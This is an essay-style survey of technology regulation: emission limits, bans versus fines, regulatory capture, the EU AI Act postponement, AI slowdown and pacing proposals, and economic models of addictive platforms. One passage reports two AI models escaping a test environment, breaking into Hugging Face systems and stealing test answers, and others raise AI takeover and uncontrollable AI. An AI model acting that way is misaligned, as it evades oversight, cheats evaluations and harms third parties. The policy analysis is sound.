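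Car emission limits show how a rule can redirect engineering without stopping it. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) describe how limits that took effect in the US in 1987 and in Europe in 1992 pushed carmakers to modify engines and fit catalytic converters. Tighter limits later led them to replace carburettors with fuel injection. AI testing is a harder case, because a compulsory month of tests delays every model by a month unless developers save time elsewhere.

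### When a ban works better than a fine

A government can charge firms for using a harmful feature or forbid it. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) compares the two policies in a model where firms tend to keep doing what they already do. Each platform chooses between an addictive feature, such as endless scrolling, and a safer design. The obstacles to switching include the work of redesigning the app and the fear of losing users. Platforms also make mistakes, though less often when a mistake would do them more harm.

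In the model, a platform keeps the feature with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the extra amount it would earn from the safer design, after switching costs and any fine, and β measures how closely it follows its own interest. If β is 1, a platform that would earn the same from either design keeps the feature half the time. The probability falls to 12 percent if a fine raises Δ to 2, and to 2 percent if it raises Δ to 4. No fine brings the probability to zero, but a ban does because it removes the feature from the platform's choices.

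This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The formula gives every available choice some probability, and nobody in the model can break a ban. Real regulators enforce bans with fines and court orders, which a platform can decide to risk. The theorems also cover only how often platforms keep the feature, not whether people are better off without it.

The model also differs from the autoplay game in that its platforms prefer the safer design once their rivals have adopted it, so a temporary ban might be enough to make them all switch permanently. In the autoplay game, a firm does better with autoplay even if its rival abstains, so autoplay would probably return as soon as the ban ended.

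A ban has the clearest advantage when inspectors can easily recognise a feature and few people benefit from it. Anyone can open an app and see whether the next video starts by itself, while a regulator that wanted to charge for the harm would have to measure how much unwanted viewing autoplay caused. But suppose that of every ten viewers, nine each lose 1 point from autoplay, and the tenth, who has trouble using a remote control, gains 12. A ban would prevent 9 points of harm and destroy 12 points of benefit. A rule that left autoplay off until a viewer turned it on could avoid most of the harm and keep the benefit.

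Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues also show why companies may fail to agree on a reform that would profit them all. Suppose a reform would gain three firms 2 each but needs the approval of all three, and one firm counts every 1 that a rival gains as a loss of 0.6 to itself. That firm counts its two rivals' combined gain of 4 as a loss of 2.4, which is more than its own gain of 2, so it refuses. A market leader that cares more about its lead than its profits could behave this way, which is one reason to prefer a law to an industry agreement.

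### How one market's rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way a large market's strict rules tend to spread elsewhere. In the 1970s, when Los Angeles had severe smog, Congress let California set tighter car emission limits than the rest of the country. Because California is such a big market, many carmakers preferred to build all their cars to its standard. Vogel told Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.*, that German manufacturers, which sold many cars in California, then pressed for similar limits in Europe.

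A strict rule in California spreads to cars sold elsewhere only when making a separate design would cost more than complying everywhere. Suppose a cleaner engine adds $200 to the cost of a car, and designing a second version costs $300 million. A company that sells a million cars outside California would pay $200 million to fit the cleaner engine to all of them, so it would sell one design everywhere. If it sold two million, the cleaner engines would cost $400 million, so it would make two versions.

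The evidence for the effect is strongest for products like cars. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to places with strict emission limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. Earlier studies of trade and environmental rules had given mixed results. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what polluters in US states spent on controlling pollution of all kinds from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". These findings are compatible because a carmaker has to meet California's limits to sell there, while a factory in Ohio can usually sell its goods in California however much it pollutes.

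Even carmakers may sell different versions of their products in different places if the rules differ enough. *Curbing Emissions* examines this risk, which arose in 2018 when the Trump administration announced a freeze on the federal fuel economy standard while California kept a stricter one. Software companies can make separate versions much more cheaply. A video app can switch off autoplay for European accounts and leave it on everywhere else, just as Meta sells its ad-free versions to Europeans. Training a separate frontier AI model for Europe would cost far more, so a European rule about how developers train their models would probably spread more easily than one about an app feature.

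### Regulators who serve the industry

The economist George Stigler gave the classic argument against trusting regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He held that an industry usually acquires the regulation it is subject to, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists now call this regulatory capture. If a rule takes $1 a year from each of 100 million customers and splits the money equally among five companies, no customer has much reason to fight it, but each company can gain $20 million a year by lobbying for it.

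Stigler pointed out that the US airline regulator had allowed no new major airlines since 1938. He also studied the weight limits that US states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport. This pattern fits a contest between interest groups better than a neutral concern for the roads, although Stigler found that states with better road surfaces also allowed heavier lorries.

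A safety rule could protect large AI companies in the same way. If compulsory tests cost $20 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would hardly notice, but one with revenue of $30 million might have to close. Critics are similarly suspicious of AI firms that seek an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei's computing threshold would spare many small developers, but a new company building a frontier model would still have to pay for the tests.

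The German carmakers complicate Stigler's argument. They wanted strict European limits partly because the limits would hurt rivals that had not yet learned to build cleaner cars, and Perkins and Neumayer report that the German firms did gain an advantage, at least for a time. The carmakers used regulation for their own benefit, but it also made exhausts cleaner. Self-interested lobbying therefore does not prove that a rule is bad. It matters more whether the rule reduces the harm or, like the ban on new airlines, mainly keeps competitors out.

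### People who adjust to the rule

Even an honest regulator may fail because people change their behaviour. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully. If a seat belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent but drivers then have 25 percent more crashes, as many drivers die as before. Pedestrians are worse off because there are more crashes and seat belts don't protect them.

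Engineering studies had suggested that US road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the safety devices that the government required from the 1960s. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict deaths without the rules, and found that about as many people died with them. His data over time also suggested that the devices saved people in cars at the expense of pedestrians. A comparison between states did not show this shift, which weakens the evidence that careless driving explained his results. Later research mostly found that less of the devices' benefit was offset.

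A viewer whose video app stops by itself may likewise open another app. This would be less of a problem if a rule covered every app than if one company dropped autoplay on its own. Peltzman's explanation also assumes that drivers choose how much risk to take and trade some of their new safety for speed. If autoplay keeps people watching longer than they want to, many will not want to make up the lost viewing, so the offset should be smaller.

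### Innovation without prior permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the US policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, through education, lawsuits and existing consumer law. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict an invention should have to show that it would do serious harm. In his view, people notice the injuries that a new product causes but not the useful products that nobody built because approval was too slow or expensive. Dittmer's proposal would instead require platforms to prove that their designs are safe.

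Amodei provides some evidence for Thierer's worry. He wants AI rules modelled partly on those for aircraft and drugs, but he complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the US or European approval system. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. An AI regulator could become equally slow. If a model stays competitive for six months, a two-month approval process takes up a third of that time. Customers would have to wait even if the delay gave no developer an advantage over another.

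The case for acting after harm occurs is strongest when the damage is small enough to repair. A platform can quickly remove autoplay, though its users won't get back the sleep they lost. Nobody can recall a pathogen built with an AI model's help. Thierer accepts precaution when a harm is likely and would be catastrophic or irreversible, so he and Amodei differ less over the principle than over whether AI meets those conditions.

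### The fear of new media

Thierer and others also doubt that the public can judge a new technology calmly. They see the alarm about social media as a moral panic, meaning fear out of proportion to the danger. The psychologist Amy Orben describes the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on radio and film. People later had similar fears about television and video games. Orben complains that researchers start almost from scratch each time, and that their answers come too late to guide policy.

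Such fears can produce bad rules. In 1954, comic book publishers adopted a code that banned vampires and werewolves, after the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile crime and the US Senate held hearings. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics, later showed that Wertham had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

This history is a good reason to ask for evidence before regulating, but it can't replace the evidence. Some past worries, such as those about cigarettes and slot machines, were right. Recommendation algorithms also differ from radio because they can learn what keeps each child's attention and change what they show to suit. And although most people who grew up with radio turned out well, it may still have harmed some of them.

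### Governments compete too

Governments can face the same competitive pressure as the firms they regulate. Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth €3 billion a year and cost companies €1 billion, but companies that left for a country without the rule would take €3 billion in wages and taxes with them. A government acting alone would lose €1 billion. If its neighbours adopted the rule too, companies would have no reason to leave and the country would gain €2 billion.

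Wikipedia's *California effect* (2018) calls the resulting race to the bottom the "Delaware effect", after the US state known for attracting companies with its business law. Perkins and Neumayer describe a milder form, "regulatory chill", in which governments become reluctant to raise standards, even if they don't cut them.

Moving abroad does not exempt a company from rules about what it may sell. The EU's AI Act covers American and Chinese companies that sell AI systems in Europe, so the pressure on European governments is subtler. A European start-up makes most of its early sales at home, so it has to comply from the beginning, while an American one can grow at home before selling in Europe. European businesses may also get new AI products later than their competitors abroad.

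### Why the EU postponed part of its AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a robot perform surgery. Most of these requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, according to OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules*.

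Governments openly gave foreign competition as a reason. "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," said the French AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, after noting that the US and China led the AI race. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) also quotes the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who wanted to "first build the products" and then check that they were safe. This is close to Thierer's position. The European Commission proposed the delay the next day, partly to head off criticism from large technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025).

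The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives more practical reasons for it. The technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's guide to that law's timetable.

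The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply. It set these dates:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
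| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without consent or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

As of December 2026, the new ban and the marking rule apply to all the systems they cover, while the main high-risk rules are a year away. The standards bodies have published one of the missing standards, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025, although the companies had also requested this delay in their letter. The change therefore gave more relief to firms that use AI for hiring or lending than to developers of frontier models.

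Stigler's theory explains some of the details. Siemens and ASML wanted machinery taken out of the Act, and lawmakers agreed, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). But the companies won less than a full exemption, because the Commission must now write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Reuters also reports that critics accused Europe of "caving in to Big Tech", that a technology lobby group thought the changes too small, and that the rules are still considered the strictest in the world.

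Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the sceptics' side. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because companies will face most of the same duties later. For some products, though, the delay may have a lasting effect. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies now have 16 more months to launch hiring or lending software on those terms, and a reason to do so before December 2027.

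The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* had asked the Commission to wait until six months after all the standards and guidance were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If the remaining standards are late again, companies can make the same case for another delay in 2027, and European governments will still be worried about the US and China.

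## The view that development should be slowed

Supporters of an AI slowdown want to give lawmakers and safety researchers more time to prepare for the technology, whereas the EU gave companies more time to prepare for its rules. Their premises are that AI capabilities are growing faster than developers can make models safe or governments can write laws, that harm from AI could be irreversible, and that people would use the extra time well enough to make that harm less likely.

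*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons to accept the first premise. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), two of the company's models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

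The break-in did little damage. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can fail, but the forecast is Amodei's guess. People could also recover from a loss of that size, so the forecast does not establish the second premise. To support that premise, advocates of slowing development point to worse possibilities, such as AI-designed biological weapons or AI systems that humans can no longer control.

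### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that delaying AI by a year would make society lose 10 units of benefit but cut the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent. On average, the delay would prevent 5 percent of the harm a disaster would do. It would therefore be worthwhile if the disaster would do more than 200 units of harm, which is equivalent to losing twenty years of AI's benefits.

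Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk. If researchers make little progress and the risk falls only from 10 to 9 percent, the loss from a disaster must exceed 1,000 to justify the delay. If a careless rival uses the year to take the lead and adds 2 points of risk, the net reduction is 3 points and the loss from a disaster must exceed about 333. Each further year needs its own justification. If delaying a second year, at a further loss of 10, lowers the risk from 5 to 4 percent, it is worthwhile only if a disaster would cause a loss above 1,000, even though the threshold for the first year was 200.

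People who fear human extinction think the harm would far exceed all these figures, so they favour long delays even for small reductions in risk. Someone who expects nothing worse than expensive hacking may think even a one-year delay is too long. Delay also means losing benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and slower medical research would mean more deaths like his.

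### Learning before everyone depends on it

A society can also adopt a technology step by step and watch what happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice. Each sector of the model's economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

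In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Quiet years are therefore reassuring. The chance falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 8 percent after twenty. A planner who cares about everyone should adopt the technology in a sector once

this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

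where *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster arrives (5 percent), *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back (one half), and *L* is everything the sector would lose by being stuck. At the start, the gain must exceed 0.5 percent of *L*. After twenty quiet years, 0.2 percent is enough. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first, and adoption should begin slowly and speed up later.

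If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. Under the formula, about 29 percent of sectors would be using the new technology by year 30 in the first case, but only 14 percent in the second. A faster-growing technology is more useful, but it would also do more damage if it went wrong, and when its future benefits are so large, waiting a little longer sacrifices only a small part of them. The result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

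Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for social media platforms. A single tax on all uses would slow companies down but would not change which of them adopted first. A government could change the order by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it had a longer safety record. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI follow similar reasoning.

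The 40- and 60-year figures rest on guessed inputs, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024) reaches a less cautious conclusion for cases where people discover harms mainly through use, because wider adoption then reveals problems sooner. Learning this way works best when people can still undo the adoption.

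The model also covers only the use of a technology, while the Hugging Face break-in began in a developer's own tests. Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks would not have prevented it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore give a stronger argument for introducing AI gradually than for stopping its development.

### The pause that Amodei rejected

Acemoglu was nevertheless one of more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The labs seem to have ignored the letter, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. As in the autoplay game, nobody could penalise labs that carried on.

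Amodei thinks the pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models show some of this behaviour, so researchers can study it directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

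This is a good argument about laboratory research, but lawmakers and inspectors could have started work without a more capable model. A six-month pause in 2023 might have let them start earlier on the testing rules that Amodei now wants. Waiting is also risky by Amodei's own reasoning, because the models researchers can learn the most from are the ones that can do the most damage if they escape.

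Anthropic's competitive position has changed too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is now winning the AI race. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's advantage, so Anthropic has more to gain from one than it did in 2023. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his company's interest in a slowdown is a reason for someone else to set its terms.

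### Stopping until it is safe

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would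 need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing models.

A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, after little more than four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, though they admit restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips, and governments could respond to violations with sanctions or, ultimately, by disrupting the offending project.

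Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their proposed treaty. It would also sacrifice useful AI and create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think avoiding even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. Readers who put the chance at 0.1 percent could accept their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would pause first and negotiate afterwards. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. This plan depends less on trust than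 a permanent promise would, but the US would give up some of its lead before knowing how China would respond.

### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, such as ways to verify that every company is complying. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full statement, which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

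The signatures of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure. But only a minority of staff signed, about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, according to one count that Mowshowitz quotes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the mild wording made a threat to human survival sound like an ordinary engineering problem. A harsher text would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

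Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

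White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic committed to the first step, and within two days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a US law. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable new model to develop further models. The government could block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as adding that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

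The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. The more a new model sped up research, the more the wait would slow progress. If a model let researchers work 10 percent faster, waiting 60 days to use it would mean losing 6 days of progress at their old speed. If it made them twice as fast, they would lose 60 days. A company could still use the new model for safety research during the wait, which would shift some effort toward safety.

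Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists what Anthropic has done without waiting for a law. It adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls that a long delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

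Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on the day Amodei's essay appeared, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), co-founder Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A poor measure would fail to slow development and could push companies toward whatever kinds of training it overlooks.

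*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a slowdown law because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, which is a long time if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months.

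The government has already held models back without such a law. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Officials had published few rules, so companies could not easily tell what would satisfy them.

The proposals differ most in what would end the restriction:

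| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs | The passing of time |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No set time | Left open | Scientific agreement and public support |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Possibly decades | A council led by the US and China | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
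| Staff statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Left open | Governments, with the companies | Left open |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Nothing, but progress slows | Ideally a year or two gained | Companies, then governments | Left open |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Using new models to build others; models without adequate safeguards | 60 to 90 days per model; no set time for blocked models | A government agency | The end of the wait, or better safeguards |
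| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Progress beyond each limit | No set time | The labs, by agreement | Evidence of adequate safeguards |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | AI research and development | Until talks succeed or fail | The US, then the parties to a deal | A deal on a slower pace, or China's refusal |
| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Models the regulator blocks or, under the MONITOR Act, has not approved | No set time | A new federal regulator | The regulator's decision |

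### Would people use the extra time?

A pause with a fixed end date can expire before the necessary work is done. European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the AI Act, and AI researchers or lawmakers could also miss theirs. A pause that ends only when the work is done avoids this problem. But somebody has to judge whether it is done, and Lifland thinks the science of AI risk is too immature to prevent disputes over such decisions. If no evidence could satisfy the judge, the pause would become a permanent ban.

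Companies may also spend the time on the wrong work. A developer that puts off a training run can keep improving its methods and buying chips, then train a more powerful model than it would have otherwise. Lifland notes that Anthropic's six-week delay does not stop its other research and development. More encouragingly, Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. A law could require such evidence, since outsiders can count reassigned researchers more easily than measure progress in alignment.

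Nobody knows how much time alignment needs. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too few. Others hope AI models will soon do much of the research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may not be able to solve the problem, and that models capable of solving it may be too dangerous to trust. Amodei's figure of a year or two falls between these positions. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) doubt that the proposed waiting period would gain even that long.

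The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that the driver should stop, and that Amodei proposes only to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85. Slowing down achieves nothing if the car just reaches the edge later, but a slower car can stop in a shorter distance, which helps a driver who can see some way ahead. For AI, stopping in time would require tests that reveal a dangerous ability before a model can use it, and a developer or regulator willing to act on the results.

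Karpf doubts that the industry should be the one to decide. Amodei may extend Anthropic's delay if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. That decision will soon illustrate the difficulty, because Anthropic will be judging its own work while any rival that keeps training gains on it with every extra week.

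## Does rivalry make products more harmful? Models and evidence

A rival can make a company either more or less careful. In *Addictive Platforms* (2022), the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim find both effects in one model of free apps. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether users have time to spare.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a platform earns money from the time people spend on it and chooses how addictive to be. They define a more addictive platform as one that is worth less to join but on which each further minute is worth more. Read receipts in a messaging app may fit this definition, because the pressure to reply makes the app less pleasant but keeps people checking it. The platforms choose their designs first. The user then sees how addictive each one is, decides which to join and divides her time among them.

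One of their formulas, scaled to give round numbers, is

value of a platform = 12 × (1 − 2^(*d* − *a*))

where *a* is the hours she spends on it and *d* is its addictiveness, also in hours. If *d* is zero, one hour is worth 6 points and two hours are worth 9. If *d* is half an hour, she needs the first half hour just to get back to zero, as a smoker needs the first cigarette of the day to feel normal.

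### When users have no time to spare

Suppose the user has two free hours a day and nothing better to do with them. If there is only one platform, it gets both hours without being addictive, and she scores 9 points. If there are two platforms and neither is addictive, she spends an hour on each and scores 12, because she enjoys the variety.

But each platform can now take time from the other. If A raises its addictiveness to 10 minutes, the user gives it 65 minutes and B 55, because she moves time to A until one more minute would be worth the same on either platform. B has the same reason to become more addictive. Both stop raising it at about 25 minutes, when each platform is worth 4 points to her, or 8 together. She would also get 8 by dropping one and spending both hours on the other, so a platform that went any further would lose her. Each platform still gets one hour, as it would have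 if neither had become addictive.

| Market | Addictiveness | User's total |
|---|---|---|
| One free platform | None | 9 |
| Two free rivals | 25 minutes | 8 |
| Three free rivals | 10 minutes | 10.5 |
| Two free platforms that both hold back | None | 12 |
| Two rivals that each charge a fee worth 3 | None | 6 |

Adding a second platform makes the user worse off, but adding a third makes her better off than she was with one. With three, she loses less by dropping any one of them, so each has to treat her better to keep her. She also gets more variety. The model therefore doesn't support the rule that more rivals mean more harm. It does show that when platforms compete for a fixed amount of users' time, they treat users worse than they would if they all held back.

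The comparison with a single platform also depends on how that platform chooses between equally profitable designs. It would get the same two hours from the user even if it were so addictive that she gained almost nothing. Ichihashi and Kim assume that it chooses the design that is best for her. If it chose the one that was worst for her, competition would help. They don't need this assumption if addictive features cost money to build, because a platform with no rival would avoid that expense.

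### When competition helps

Competition limits addictive design better when users have plenty of spare time. Suppose someone has five hours available but would spend only one on an app that wasn't addictive. A single platform can gain up to four more hours by being addictive, and it will make itself more addictive until she is close to quitting. If there is a rival, she can quit one app and still use the other, so both may have to be less addictive. This benefit can disappear if time on one app doesn't make time on another more burdensome to her, because each platform can then treat her as if it had no rival.

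In the model, competition also leads platforms to give up addictiveness completely if people can use only one, because platforms then have to compete to be the one they choose. But most people can easily keep several apps on a phone.

Rivalry, then, is more likely to be the problem if addictive features take time mostly from other apps rather than from the rest of life. Viewers in the Netflix experiment saved 21 minutes a day by turning off autoplay, and that time could have gone to YouTube or to sleep.

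Even when users have plenty of time, rivalry makes platforms more addictive if addictive features are expensive enough to build. A platform without rivals would not gain enough extra user time to justify the expense, but one with rivals also gains the time it takes from them. In that case, all the platforms would earn more if they agreed to limit these features. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that platforms could let users hide "likes" or stop endless scrolling. They add that one platform could buy another, since it would not gain by taking time from an app it owned. Rosenquist and colleagues, by contrast, want regulators to block mergers that reduce competition on quality.

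Most of these results assume that the user foresees the danger before she joins. Unless addictive features are expensive to build, the main limit on how addictive a platform becomes is that she might not join. Someone who expects to check an app for five minutes but stays for an hour won't be deterred in this way, so the model probably understates how addictive apps would become for such users. The model also has only one user, so it leaves out the friends who keep people on a network.

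### Limits on use, and fees

Some governments have tried to limit use directly. In 2007 China made game developers reduce or stop rewards after a certain number of hours of play. A proposed US law, the SMART Act, would have required social media companies to limit users' time on their platforms.

Ichihashi and Kim find that a limit on total time can help users who would otherwise have time left over, because platforms gain less by trying to hold them longer. In the two-hour example, a total limit of one hour would cut addictiveness from 25 minutes to 8, but the user would get only 5.4 points instead of 8 because she has no better use for the other hour. A limit of one hour on each platform could give her the full 12 points, because neither platform could win extra time by being addictive.

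Users cannot get the same result by setting their own timers. One person's timer does not change how a platform designs its app for millions of people, so each user in the model prefers to keep all her time available, even though a shared limit could help everyone.

A platform that charges a flat fee has no reason to make its app addictive, because it earns nothing from extra minutes. But in the example, users pay so much that they are worse off than with free, addictive apps. Two calm apps are worth 12 points together and one is worth 9, so each can charge 3 before the user drops it, which leaves her with 6. Free, addictive apps have to leave her with 8, because the time she would save by dropping one is worth more to her on the other. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users are worse off with fees whenever their total time is fixed and there are at least two platforms.

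### A calm rival and an addictive one

In other models, the rival has a different business or design. In *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, the management scholar Hemant Bhargava (2023) studies a free platform whose rival charges a subscription fee for the same content without addictive features. Some users like addictive features, and the rest dislike them to varying degrees. When the free platform becomes more addictive, it loses some users but earns more from each one who stays.

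If a fifth of users like the features and the model's other constants are 1, the free platform keeps 60 percent of users and chooses an addictiveness of 1.5 when the two platforms compete. Without a rival, it would choose 3.75 if the content is worth 3 to each user, so competition cuts its addictiveness by more than half. Hemant Bhargava presents this reduction as the general effect of competition.

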